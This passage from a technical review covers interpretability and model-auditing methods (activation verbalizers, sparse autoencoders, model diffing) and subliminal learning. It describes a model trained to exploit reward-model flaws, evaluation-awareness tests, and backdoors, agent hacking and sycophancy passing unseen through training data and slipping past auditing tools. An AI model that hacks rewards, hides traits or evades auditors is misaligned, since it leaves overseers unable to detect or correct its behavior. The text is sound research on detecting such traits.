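The autoencoder's most impressive result raises the same question as PersonaQA. Anthropic researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models favor this. It learned about the flaws from made-up documents about a fictional University of Oxford study.

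Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder and an SAE for this model on general text that did not include the documents. They then gave the tools to an AI agent and asked it to work out why the model behaved oddly. With the autoencoder, the agent could identify the cause without seeing any of the model's training data. The SAE did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, the most important concept. The verbalizer could express that concept and sometimes named the Oxford study.

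But the verbalizer began as a copy of the modified model, so its weights already contained the fictional study. It could have mentioned the study from memory, as the PersonaQA readers did with their own associations. Some evidence against this is that verbalizers trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not the general idea of reward-model bias, which earlier work with SAEs had not found at later layers either. If the verbalizers had relied on memory alone, the choice of layer should have made little difference.

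The reverse test from PersonaQA would help settle the matter. Researchers could give activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku, which never learned about the study, to the same verbalizer and count how often the verbalizer still mentions Oxford.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the subject, so it had every concept the subject had. The autoencoder's success therefore does not show that a model lacking some of those concepts, such as an older model from another company, could have named the study.

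### Transfers that worked

Autoencoders seem to work on close relatives of the model they were trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study it carefully. Anthropic also released autoencoders for several open models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a released verbalizer the directions of SAE features instead of whole activations. It sometimes produced reasonable labels, and they say they have no idea why.

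In June 2026 an independent researcher extended this method to two unrelated models, using Gemma 3 27B's verbalizer to describe features from Qwen2.5 7B. The researcher fitted a linear map between the models on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, converted 45 Qwen features, and used a text-similarity model to compare Gemma's descriptions with those from Qwen's own verbalizer. On average, Gemma's description of a feature scored 0.16 higher in similarity to Qwen's description of the same feature than to Qwen's descriptions of the other features. Mixing each converted feature with a typical Gemma activation raised this margin to 0.21.

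One feature was labeled "food and recipes". After the transfer, Gemma's verbalizer described it as a feature for preparing mushrooms, which kept the cooking theme but added a wrong detail. Someone with only this description would conclude that Qwen had a feature for mushrooms.

*SAEVerbalizer*, from August 2026, is a larger study of the same idea. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained Gemma 3 27B to write labels for its own SAE features, using 48,000 existing labels that had passed a quality filter. To read features from the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3, they fitted an affine map $A(x) = Wx + b$ on ordinary text that both models had processed. A feature is a change in an activation, so the researchers convert it by the change it causes after mapping, and the offset $b$ cancels:

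$$A(h + v) - A(h) = Wv$$

A judge then decided whether each new label agreed with the existing one. The table compares the 27B model with verbalizers trained for each small model, on two sets of 1,000 features. The existing labels in the second set had to meet a stricter quality standard.

| Source of the features | Verbalizer | Standard set | Stricter set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | its own | 17.6% | 14.7% |
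| Gemma 3 1B | 27B, through the map | 18.2% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | its own | 37.6% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27B, through the map | 32.8% | 32.1% |

The 27B verbalizer scored 52.3% and 56.1% on its own features. The transfer therefore didn't lower scores for the 1B model, whose own verbalizer was weak, but lowered them by five to seven points for the 4B model. Meng and colleagues ran each configuration once, and all the models belong to one family and use the same tokenizer.

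The score measures agreement with an existing label, which may be wrong. For example, one feature labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states" was most active on the word "forever", which was also the verbalizer's description. The quality filter also removed features whose examples had no clear pattern or whose labels did not fit the examples, so the test would probably have left out any concept in a small model that no labelling model could describe.

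### Why some transfers work and others fail

These results can be reconciled with the failures on PersonaQA and between Llama and Ministral, partly because the tasks differ. The successful transfers involved a feature's theme, such as cooking, while the failures involved specific facts, such as a particular person's country. Li and colleagues found the same difference within one experiment: Ministral often got the topic of Llama's activations right but none of the currencies. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) retests several verbalizers, including Patchscopes and activation oracles, with separate questions about a text's gist and its details.

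Themes are probably easier to translate because both models learned a theme such as cooking from similar text, and the ordinary text used to fit a map contains many examples of it. The link between Mohammad Aziz and France exists only in the subject model, so a map fitted on Wikipedia sentences would not learn to translate it. The number of options does not explain the difference, since picking one feature out of 45 takes about 5.5 bits of information and picking one country out of ten takes only 3.3.

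How the researchers connected the models also matters, but the presence of a trained map does not separate the successful transfers from the failures. The Ministral reader trained directly on Llama's activations. For Patchscopes, Li and colleagues fitted an affine map between the two families, and accuracy ranged from 0.00 to 0.14. However, Patchscopes reached only 0.04 to 0.22 within Llama using the same single pair of layers, so there was little accuracy to lose in mapping between families.

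In the transfers that worked, the verbalizer first learned to read its own model, and a separate map then learned to match the two models' activations on the same text. Ministral had to learn both skills at once from questions and answers. The experiment with Llama 3.1 70B comes closest to a controlled test, since the reader and the data stayed the same, and the pre-trained map made a large difference. Even with that map, the 70B model was still far worse than the 8B model at describing the 8B model's whole activations.

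In both successful transfers, the larger model read the smaller model's activations. Gemma 3 27B very likely has all the common concepts that Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 3 1B has, so the experiments tested whether a map could transfer a concept, not what happens when the reading model lacks it. None of these studies had a small, older verbalizer describe a much stronger model.

Li and colleagues suggest a better test, in which researchers collect inputs that the two models answer differently and check whether the reader changes its answer when it receives the subject's activations. The inputs could concern events that happened after the reader's training data ends. If the reader reported such an event from the activations alone, and the input text did not reveal it, the information could only have come from the subject.

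## Studies that describe models' outputs with a fixed reader

Researchers who study companies' strongest models usually have only text to work with. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to read answers from ten newer systems and listed every difference that passed their checks. Two other methods described the same answers, so readers can compare what kinds of behavior each method reported and left out.

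### From 1,000 prompts to ten hypotheses

The researchers sampled 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and collected answers from all ten systems. Let $f_i(m)$ be the share of model $m$'s answers in which feature $i$ of Llama's SAE is active. To find what sets a target model $t$ apart, the researchers compare it with whichever other model has the highest share:

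$$\Delta_i = f_i(t) - \max_{m \neq t} f_i(m)$$

This test is strict enough to exclude a feature that separates two systems from the other eight. Suppose that a feature is active in 62% of Grok-4's answers, 60% of GPT-5's and 5% of each of the others'. Grok-4 and GPT-5 differ by 2 points, below the cutoff of 3, so the feature drops out. The test also cannot detect a habit that all ten systems share.

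The method takes the 200 features with the largest differences, and Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a new label for each from examples in the answers. Gemini then condenses the labels into at most ten hypotheses, each describing a kind of answer in a sentence or two. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also the judge, and decides whether each answer fits each hypothesis. A hypothesis counts as valid if it applies to the two sets of answers at rates more than one point apart.

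The researchers first tried the method on differences they already knew. They compared film descriptions from one genre with the rest, and ordinary answers with answers in an altered tone. GPT-5 rated how well the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. When GPT-5 read the two sets of texts and described the main difference itself, its descriptions scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones. Some of the feature matches were indirect. For an "organized" tone, the top feature's label was about transitions between questions and answers in educational content, and someone had to look at the text to see the connection.

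### What Llama detected in newer models

Grok-4 asked the user for more context 45.6 points more often than GPT-5, the second-highest system on that measure, and offered further help 46.3 points more often. One prompt was a riddle about a carton of eggs, with a final question about how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle hadn't mentioned a basket before that question, considered the possible readings, and asked for more context. Jiang and colleagues call its caution with ambiguous questions surprising.

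Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with phrases such as "Of course!" 50.9 percentage points more often than any other system. GPT-OSS-120B used tables 38.1 points more often, and its answers contained malformed characters 35.4 points more often, though these characters may come from how the answers were stored.

In another study, researchers compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. They kept only features that became more frequent with every new model, and relabelled the 50 with the largest overall increase. Newer models gave more nuanced explanations that acknowledged trade-offs, and from GPT-4.1 onward they offered follow-ups tailored to the user. The researchers also looked for pairs of prompt and answer features that increasingly occurred together. One pair suggested that, when playing a character, newer models more often described objects as if they were alive. On 185 new role-play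 prompts, the judge confirmed the increase and found such descriptions in almost all of GPT-5's answers.

Requiring an increase at every step makes the trend easy to interpret, but it excludes a behavior that appeared in one model and that OpenAI removed from the next.

The researchers also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems with a message that it was being evaluated. Step-by-step analysis became 22.3 points more common than with no message. But a message that it was being deployed made a similar trait 18.2 points more common. Adding either message therefore changed the answers, and the comparison gives little evidence that the model responds specifically to being tested.

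These findings all concern common behaviors with familiar names. They show that an older reader can describe much of what newer models do, at least when the behavior is old.

### Other methods on the same answers

For comparison, the researchers built two pipelines without an SAE. In both, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the systems' answers to each prompt and wrote down the differences. One pipeline then summarized these notes, and the other grouped similar notes and described each group.

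Because Llama had to process each answer only once, the SAE method used 3.5 million tokens to compare ten systems, while the other pipelines used 25.3 and 27.5 million. With only two sets of answers to compare, the other pipelines used roughly twice as many tokens as the SAE method. These totals exclude training the SAE and writing its original labels, which Goodfire had already done.

The SAE's hypotheses also had larger frequency differences on average. But each method reported real differences that the other did not (numbers are the judge's differences in percentage points):

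| Comparison | Reported with the SAE | Reported by a language-model pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B with nine other systems | malformed characters (35.4) | "TL;DR" summaries (16.6), curt refusals (3.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with nine other systems | sarcastic agreement, especially in role-play (1.2) | extended analogies (7.6) |
| LLaVA-Next with Vicuna 7B, the model it came from | appeals to what everybody supposedly knows (15.9) | faulty reasoning (5.3), factual errors (2.3) |
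| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without the deployment message | colons that introduce a breakdown (16.3) | incomplete or missing code (12.5) |

The omissions in the last two rows matter most. Someone who read only the SAE's findings about LLaVA-Next would learn that it had an odd manner but not that it reasoned badly. In the deployment test, the SAE method reported five valid differences, all about how Gemini explained its work, but omitted that Gemini's answers more often lacked complete code. No single token marks the absence of code, so it is unclear which feature would have activated.

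Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, repeated the comparison with the same Llama SAE and an improved language-model pipeline. They collected answers to 1,000 real user prompts for each of three pairs of models, and tested the resulting hypotheses on 500 other prompts. They had made or chosen two of the pairs for a known difference, so they could also check whether the hypotheses omitted it.

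The first pair was Qwen 2.5 7B and a copy trained to give risky financial advice, a kind of training that also makes a model's behavior worse on unrelated subjects. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The language-model pipeline described it as unethical, dangerous or harmful, while the SAE method described it as counterintuitive and potentially harmful, with overconfident, simplified solutions. Only the language-model pipeline reported that the altered model made up facts and gave much shorter answers (68 tokens on average, compared with 496 for the original).

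The second pair was Gemma 2 9B and a copy that had learned to assume its user was a woman. Neither method detected the assumption. Kempf and colleagues then checked whether the answers contained it. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. Each model answered each of those 57 prompts 200 times, and the judges found the assumption in fewer than 7% of either model's answers. The copy did make the assumption on other prompts, such as what to wear to a wedding. The methods therefore failed because of the choice of prompts, and even a reader with a perfect vocabulary would have missed the assumption.

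The third pair was two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The language-model pipeline described the change as more tables that organize information, while the SAE method described it as more pipe and hyphen characters.

Overall, Kempf and colleagues found the two methods about equally accurate in three comparisons, each between only two models. This is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' earlier finding that, in two-model comparisons, the SAE's hypotheses covered the differences about as well as the baselines' or slightly worse. The SAE's earlier lead came from comparisons of many systems.

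Ranking differences by frequency can also bury the ones that matter most. Let $f$ be the share of answer pairs in which the judge sees the behavior, and $a$ the share of those in which it appears in the predicted model. The usual score combines them:

$$\text{frequency difference} = f\,(2a - 1)$$

For the altered Qwen, harmful advice had $f = 0.034$ and $a = 1$, so it scored 3.4 points. Shorter answers had $f = 0.826$ and $a = 0.942$, so they scored 73 points. A summary limited to the largest differences would include the shorter answers but might well omit the harmful advice.

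### Where the reader loses information

Missing labels are the most obvious gap in Llama's vocabulary. If Goodfire did remove harmful features, relabelling might recover some of them, since it needs only examples of when a feature is active. It can't help if the supplier no longer provides the feature's activations. The existing labels also overlap heavily. 537 features share the label "Offensive request from the user", so there are far fewer concepts than labels.

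A search experiment gives a better idea of which properties the reader handles badly. Jiang and colleagues had it rank 10,000 texts by how well they fit a stated property, using the features whose labels seemed most relevant. They compared it with a phrase search, in which a language model writes examples of the property and an embedding model finds similar texts. The score is average precision, which is 1 if every matching text ranks above all the others. These are some of the properties with the largest gaps between the two methods:

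| Property | Label of the top feature | SAE | Phrase search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer repeats itself | Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Answer mixes languages | Language switching points in multilingual conversations | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Answer is brief | Instructions requesting brief or concise responses | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Answer asks the user a question | The assistant soliciting user opinion or input through questions | 0.16 | 0.50 |
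| Text is sexually explicit | Sexually explicit erotic narrative passages | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Text is angry or hostile | Aggressive or hostile actions being actively carried out | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The low scores for sexual and hostile text fit the suspicion that Goodfire removed harmful features, but they don't prove it. Relevant features remained, and the reader also did badly on harmless properties, such as questions about programming. Some labels describe something slightly different from the property in question. The top feature for brevity, for example, is about requests for short answers, which may help explain why the SAE method never reported that the altered Qwen's answers were short.

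The result for questions is odd, because asking the user for more detail was one of Grok-4's clearest traits. However, detecting a difference between models is easier than identifying the individual answers that show it. A feature that catches only a fifth of all such questions can still be active far more often for one model than for another.

Jiang and colleagues report that the SAE works best on text like the chatbot conversations it was trained on, but the results fit this pattern only loosely. With fixed settings, the SAE scored higher than phrase search on chatbot answers (0.42 to 0.37) but also on short stories (0.47 to 0.41), and it scored lower on users' prompts (0.36 to 0.41). Relabelling the features with examples from a similar kind of text improved the search, so part of any advantage on text like the training data comes from the labels.

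The system that supplied the features accepted at most 2,048 tokens, so the researchers analyzed only texts within that limit. This excludes long reasoning and the records of models working as agents, where many of the behaviors that worry safety researchers would occur.

The reader also received each answer without its prompt. Kempf and colleagues point out that "Yes, you should do it" means something different after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting a friend, and they changed the method to include the prompt. Without the prompt, Llama cannot distinguish agreement with a true statement from agreement with a false one. Jiang and colleagues' judge had the same limitation because it received only the hypothesis and the answer. The method could therefore report an agreeable tone but could not confirm flattery that depends on what the user had claimed.

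Because the method keeps only each feature's highest value, it cannot distinguish one apology from ten, or a warning before instructions from a warning after them. Answer length has an effect too. If a feature has a probability $q$ of being active on any one token, independently of the others, it is active somewhere in an answer of $n$ tokens with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With $q = 0.001$, that probability is 7% for an answer of 68 tokens and 39% for one of 496. The model that writes longer answers will therefore seem to show more of almost every feature, but the table of features has no entry for length, which causes the difference.

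Sorting texts into groups worked less well. The SAE separated artificial news stories by topic, sentiment, time and style when the researchers selected suitable features. On real tweets, neither the SAE nor the ordinary embeddings recovered the human categories of sentiment and emotion. Llama may still have had these concepts. If an SAE has many features for sadness and few for surprise, the method may divide sad tweets into several kinds before it separates sadness from surprise.

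### What the judge never checks

The judge tests only the differences that the earlier steps propose, so it cannot reveal any that those steps missed. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own framework, which "cannot assess if true differences go undetected".

Jiang and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of the target's answers that at least one hypothesis distinguishes from the other models' answers. High coverage does not mean that the hypotheses describe all of the target's behaviors. A single hypothesis about cheerful openings could cover half of a model's answers, including any that contain dangerous advice.

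Comparing the findings of two methods gives a rough estimate of how many differences both missed. Suppose one method finds 12 real differences, another finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second method found half of what the first found, so if the two methods are independent, it probably found about half of all the differences. That makes about 20 in total. Together the methods found 16, so both missed about 4. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way.

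The estimate would probably be too low here, because the methods are far from independent. In both studies, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the differences for the language-model pipelines, the new labels for the SAE method, and the verdicts for both methods. A behavior that Gemini had no concept for would be missing from both lists.

The judge can also be inconsistent about behaviors its concepts cover. Two of Gemma's answers on packing for Morocco advised modest dress, "especially for women", but Gemini classed one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral.

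### Unknown to the researcher or to the reader

Several studies have found that SAEs do worse than simple methods at detecting a concept chosen in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is the wrong way to judge SAEs. In one study they discuss, a classifier trained on SAE features failed to beat one trained directly on the model's activations across 113 tasks. They find this unsurprising, because the features come from the activations and can't contain more information. But someone has to name a concept before a classifier can be trained to detect it, whereas an SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts on its own.

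Jiang and colleagues, for example, searched 10,000 training examples of Tulu 3, an open model, for features of prompts that often occurred with particular features of answers. Prompts with mathematics, lists and mathematical notation often had answers containing "hope", because many of the example solutions ended with "I hope it is correct". Tulu learned the phrase and also used it in answers to some programming problems that had several parts and a named character. A language model that searched the same data for correlations did not report this one.

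Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it beforehand as the answer to the question. The concept may still be familiar, and the reader may already represent it. Hope and mathematics, for example, are both ordinary concepts, but finding them together was surprising. An SAE can thus help a researcher who doesn't know what to look for, but it helps much less when the reader has no concept for the behavior.

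One way to depend less on the reader's concepts is to include the subjects' own predictions. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, took about 80 million words of web pages, code, books and academic papers, and measured how probable two models considered each word in its context. They joined these two probabilities, $p_1$ and $p_2$, to a list of 768 numbers $e$ from Longformer, an older language model, which represents the word and its surroundings:

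$$x = (e,\ p_1,\ p_2)$$

They then trained an SAE with 3,000 features on these combined lists. The two probabilities would have almost no influence in a list of 770 numbers, so they scaled them up to 70% of the list's total magnitude. Each feature picks out a group of words in similar contexts that the two models predict similarly well or badly. The researchers kept a feature if the median gap between the models' probabilities was more than 0.1, or if one model's probability was typically more than 2.7 times the other's. The second test lets in rare words, such as one with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.06, which would fail the first.

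The method found differences between models that average scores did not show. Larger versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 were better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect, and the chat-trained versions were better at some kinds of dialogue. The two families' 7-billion-parameter base models had nearly identical average scores on a standard measure of prediction error (9.86 and 9.80), but differed on particular kinds of formatting and grammar.

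These probabilities improve on reading text because they can reveal a difference that the reader would not have noticed in finished answers. However, companies often withhold them for closed models. The method also tests how well models predict other people's writing, so a model's habit of flattering users might never appear. In the familiar last step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels each group of words, and Tjuatja and Neubig discard the groups that have no coherent description. This removes a lot of noise, but it would also remove any behavior for which Claude had no concept.

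### Telling models apart and describing them

A trained classifier can use differences between texts without naming them, so it can show how much distinguishing information the text contains. Researchers can then compare that with how much a description captures.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) presents such a classifier. The researchers collected many answers from each model to the same prompts and fine-tuned a text-embedding model to identify which model wrote each answer. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time on answers it had not seen from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek.

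*VibeCheck* (2024), by Lisa Dunlap and colleagues, uses named traits instead. A language model reads small samples of two models' answers, 20 in each of three rounds, and proposes traits such as friendliness or formality. Judges score further answers on each trait, and a simple statistical model uses the scores to predict which model wrote which answer. The statistical model distinguished Llama 3 70B from GPT-4 about 80% of the time using the ten most useful traits.

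The raw accuracies are not comparable, because guessing gives 20% with five models and 50% with two. One correction divides the improvement over guessing by the largest improvement possible. Another counts usable information in bits, assuming each predictor's stated confidence always equals its accuracy and the classifier's errors are spread evenly.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Share of possible improvement | Bits obtained |
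|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, five models | 97.1% | 96% | 2.07 of 2.32 (89%) |
| Ten named traits, two models | 80% | 60% | 0.28 of 1 (28%) |

The named traits miss a little over a third of what the classifier uses under the first correction, and more than two thirds under the second.

Neither figure is a reliable estimate. The figures come from different models and prompts, and some pairs of models are much easier to tell apart than others. The classifier was trained on far more answers, and a list of more than ten traits might have done better. But the judges in *VibeCheck* could compare two answers to the same prompt, while the classifier had to identify the source of each answer from that answer alone.

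It is also unclear how much of the gap consists of behavior. The classifier lost little accuracy when the researchers shuffled the words in every answer, and it did better than chance from the first few tokens alone, so much of what it uses must be favorite words and openings. Few people would call those missed behaviors. But *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* reports that models remained recognizable after another model rewrote or translated their answers, so some of the signal is in the content.

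Even if the gap is small, the traits could omit a rare but dangerous behavior. If a model gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 1,000, a trait describing that advice can change at most 0.1% of the predictions, so ten other traits could match the classifier's accuracy without it.

A better comparison would use the same answers throughout. Researchers would collect answers from two models to several thousand prompts, set some of the prompts aside for testing, and train a series of classifiers, each on what is left after one more step of the description. The numbers here are invented:

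| What the classifier receives | Bits per answer | Loss | Likely reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full text | 0.90 | | |
| The reader's activations | 0.82 | 0.08 | the reader did not compute the property |
| The strengths of all SAE features | 0.70 | 0.12 | no feature for the concept |
| Only the features with labels | 0.61 | 0.09 | missing labels |
| A judge's scores on ten reported differences | 0.25 | 0.36 | bad or overly broad labels, or omission from the summary |

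In this example, a better summary would help more than a better reader. Some losses can be negative, since a reader's processing can make a property easier to use. The researchers could focus on behavior by first having a third model rewrite every answer in a uniform style. They would also need to plant a few rare behaviors and check for each one separately, because they would hardly affect the totals.

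### Changing the reader

Researchers could use the same study design to show what a particular reader contributes by keeping the answers fixed and replacing only the reader. Jiang and colleagues made a limited comparison of this kind between Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. As far as they know, the two models' SAEs have the same design, number of features and training text.

The researchers ran three sets of 1,000 texts through both readers. The sets were biology abstracts, a general mixture of documents, and GPT-5's answers to chat prompts. For 100 features of each SAE, a judge decided which texts had the property in the feature's label, and the researchers compared its decisions with the texts on which the feature was active. They measured the match with the F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

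With new labels written for each set, the larger reader's features had a clearly higher median score than the smaller reader's on GPT-5's answers, and about the same score on the abstracts and the mixed documents. With Goodfire's original labels, each reader's scores were similar across all three sets, though the smaller reader's varied more from feature to feature. Jiang and colleagues conclude that improving these scores will take more fundamental changes to SAEs than using a bigger model.

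The experiment tested how accurately each reader's features match their labels. It did not compare which differences the two readers would detect, or whether the larger one had concepts that the smaller one lacked. The researchers also sampled only features that were active in more than 10% of the texts, which excludes nearly all rare features. Both readers belong to the Llama 3 family, so they probably lack many of the same concepts. Replacing the reader with one from a different company, or one trained after GPT-5's release, would be more informative.

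## Documented behaviors that readers missed or had no word for

A newer or larger reader helps only if it can extract what the subject model's text contains. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model acquired a trait by training on another model's text, even though readers could not find the trait in that text. They called the effect subliminal learning.

### A preference carried by lists of numbers

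*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of them. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction. When the researchers then ask about its favorite animal, the student may name cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

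Other traits can spread in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a backdoor (a behavior that only a particular trigger sets off) and of a tendency to hack when working as an agent, though the results were sensitive to the setup. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes animal preferences passing through eight new kinds of training task. When the training data consisted of summaries, a preference for whales transferred at close to 100%, while one for giraffes did not transfer at all.

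The teacher is the subject model here, and a reader has to describe its lists. Cloud and colleagues had outside language models judge the lists, and also put lists into a model's prompt as examples. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that neither method identified the trait.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tried again with a newer reader, GPT-5.4-mini. They gave it samples of the lists and had it propose system prompts (instructions placed ahead of a conversation) that might have produced them. After each round, they showed it how well its earlier proposals had predicted the data. In 20 runs covering four animals, it never named the right one. For the cat data, one proposal described a strict solver of number puzzles, which fits the lists well.

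GPT-5.4-mini has the concept of a cat, so better vocabulary or labels would not have helped. The text contains the property, but the reader cannot compute it.

### Reading the lists with the teacher's own model

Hu and colleagues prove that the lists do contain the information. Let $s^*$ be the teacher's instruction and $p(\cdot \mid x, s)$ the base model's predictions for a request $x$ under some other instruction $s$. The average loss on the teacher's data is

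$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

The first term is the same for every $s$. The second is zero when $s$ leads to the same predictions as $s^*$, and positive otherwise. The true instruction therefore fits the data at least as well as any other, and under mild assumptions it fits strictly better.

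The difference is large enough to measure. The average loss per token was 0.410 with the true instruction and 0.523 without an instruction, a gap of 0.113. A list of 30 tokens is therefore typically about $e^{3.4}$, or 30, times as probable under the true instruction, and there are 10,000 lists on which to measure the difference. But only someone who can run the teacher's base model can calculate these probabilities, and they would still have to think of the right instruction to test.

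The SALVE method searches for that instruction in two steps. It first puts 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go and tunes them until the base model predicts the lists well. It then has the same model repeat its system prompt in words, building the answer from the sentences that best predict the lists. The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

Of the other search methods, only SALVE's direct predecessor named the animal, in 7 of 20 runs. Another method found prompts that predicted the lists almost as well as SALVE's (a loss of 0.452, compared with 0.437), but they were gibberish, so a good fit to the data doesn't guarantee a readable description.

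Having the base model read the lists may not reveal the teacher's trait. Hadley and Gultepe biased some teachers by steering them instead of prompting them, then ran the base model on the resulting numbers. They found no correlation between the steering direction and the base model's activations, but they did find one with its gradients, which show how training on the lists would change the model. An SAE applied to those activations would probably miss the trait too.

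Researchers can also look for the trait after training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the change in the student's weights, using directions for individual words in the base model. But the data may still carry a trait even if the student doesn't show it. Two Llama models barely changed under the usual training, yet SALVE recovered the animal from their data. A modified training procedure then brought out the preference.

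Hu and colleagues also tested a version with ordinary text as the data. A small OLMo model scored 740,000 pairs of answers by how much an instruction to be extremely sycophantic strengthened its preference for the better-rated answer in each pair. The researchers kept the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs. Five models trained on these pairs, four of them unrelated to the scoring model, all became more sycophantic than models trained on a random selection. The trait lies in which pairs the model selected, and the pairs themselves appear unrelated to sycophancy, so a reader that describes texts one at a time has little to find.

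SALVE's descriptions were less reliable on this data. One began with a promise to give only compliments, which is close to the truth, but then discussed carbohydrates. Other verbalizers also confabulate in this way. Another SALVE description mentioned only a friendly, playful tone.

### How much the shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, which suggested that a shared starting point was necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small models whose training histories differ in known ways. They counted a student as affected if it gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student did.

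| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was much weaker but occurred more often than chance would explain, so it does not require a shared starting point. Among the OLMo models, sharing a training corpus helped slightly more than sharing starting weights.

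Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the frequencies the teacher had used. Between 40% and 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. Counting how often each number appears could therefore show that a Pythia teacher's numbers were unusual, but not that the teacher preferred bears.

### Competing explanations

The first explanation was that certain number and animal tokens are entangled, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely. Simon Schrodi and colleagues then showed that the effect persists without entangled tokens. They traced it mainly to a few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers.

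Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how those positions could teach a preference. They approximate the teacher's instruction by the average shift it causes in the activations $h$:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Adding this vector makes a model name cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. Naming cats would make sense as an effect in any model, but the change in numbers depends on arbitrary details of one model's weights. A student model can learn to reproduce the numbers by acquiring a similar vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the student's shift along its learned vector, more than half of the trait disappeared. Preferences for animals whose vectors failed to steer the model also failed to transfer.

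Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student to test whether the link between cats and numbers is accidental. The noise strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, whereas it should have weakened the transfer if the link were meaningful. They suggest that models with similar preferences, such as for tigers and for lions, need not produce similar numbers. This is harder to reconcile with *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which reports that traits form clear clusters in how they transfer.

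Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. In their tests, the effect was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

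Nief and colleagues' other finding matters more for anyone auditing a student model. They trained a student under a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. Under that prompt, 97.9% of its answers about animals mentioned wolves, compared with 0.9% under a prompt that introduced it as Qwen. Someone who tested it only under the Qwen prompt would have had almost nothing to detect, whatever concepts their reader had.

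### A new word and its definitions

SALVE depends on a model's ability to put a learned vector into words. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) studied this ability in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, following up the argument that people need new words for machine concepts. They froze Gemma 3 4B, added one invented word, and trained only its embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word at the model's input). Each training example contained a question, a request for an answer of the new kind, and an answer with some property, such as flattery or brevity. They used 2,100 examples for each property.

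The researchers then had Gemma define the word, either by giving synonyms or by answering a twelve-item questionnaire. Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the questionnaire answers into one description. Gemma had never seen a description of the word, but when the word had been trained on incorrect answers, Gemma described a complete lack of understanding of the prompt.

Such a definition might be a guess, so the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured how far Gemma's answers moved toward the training examples:

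$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the definition} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{training score} - \text{ordinary score}}$$

| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
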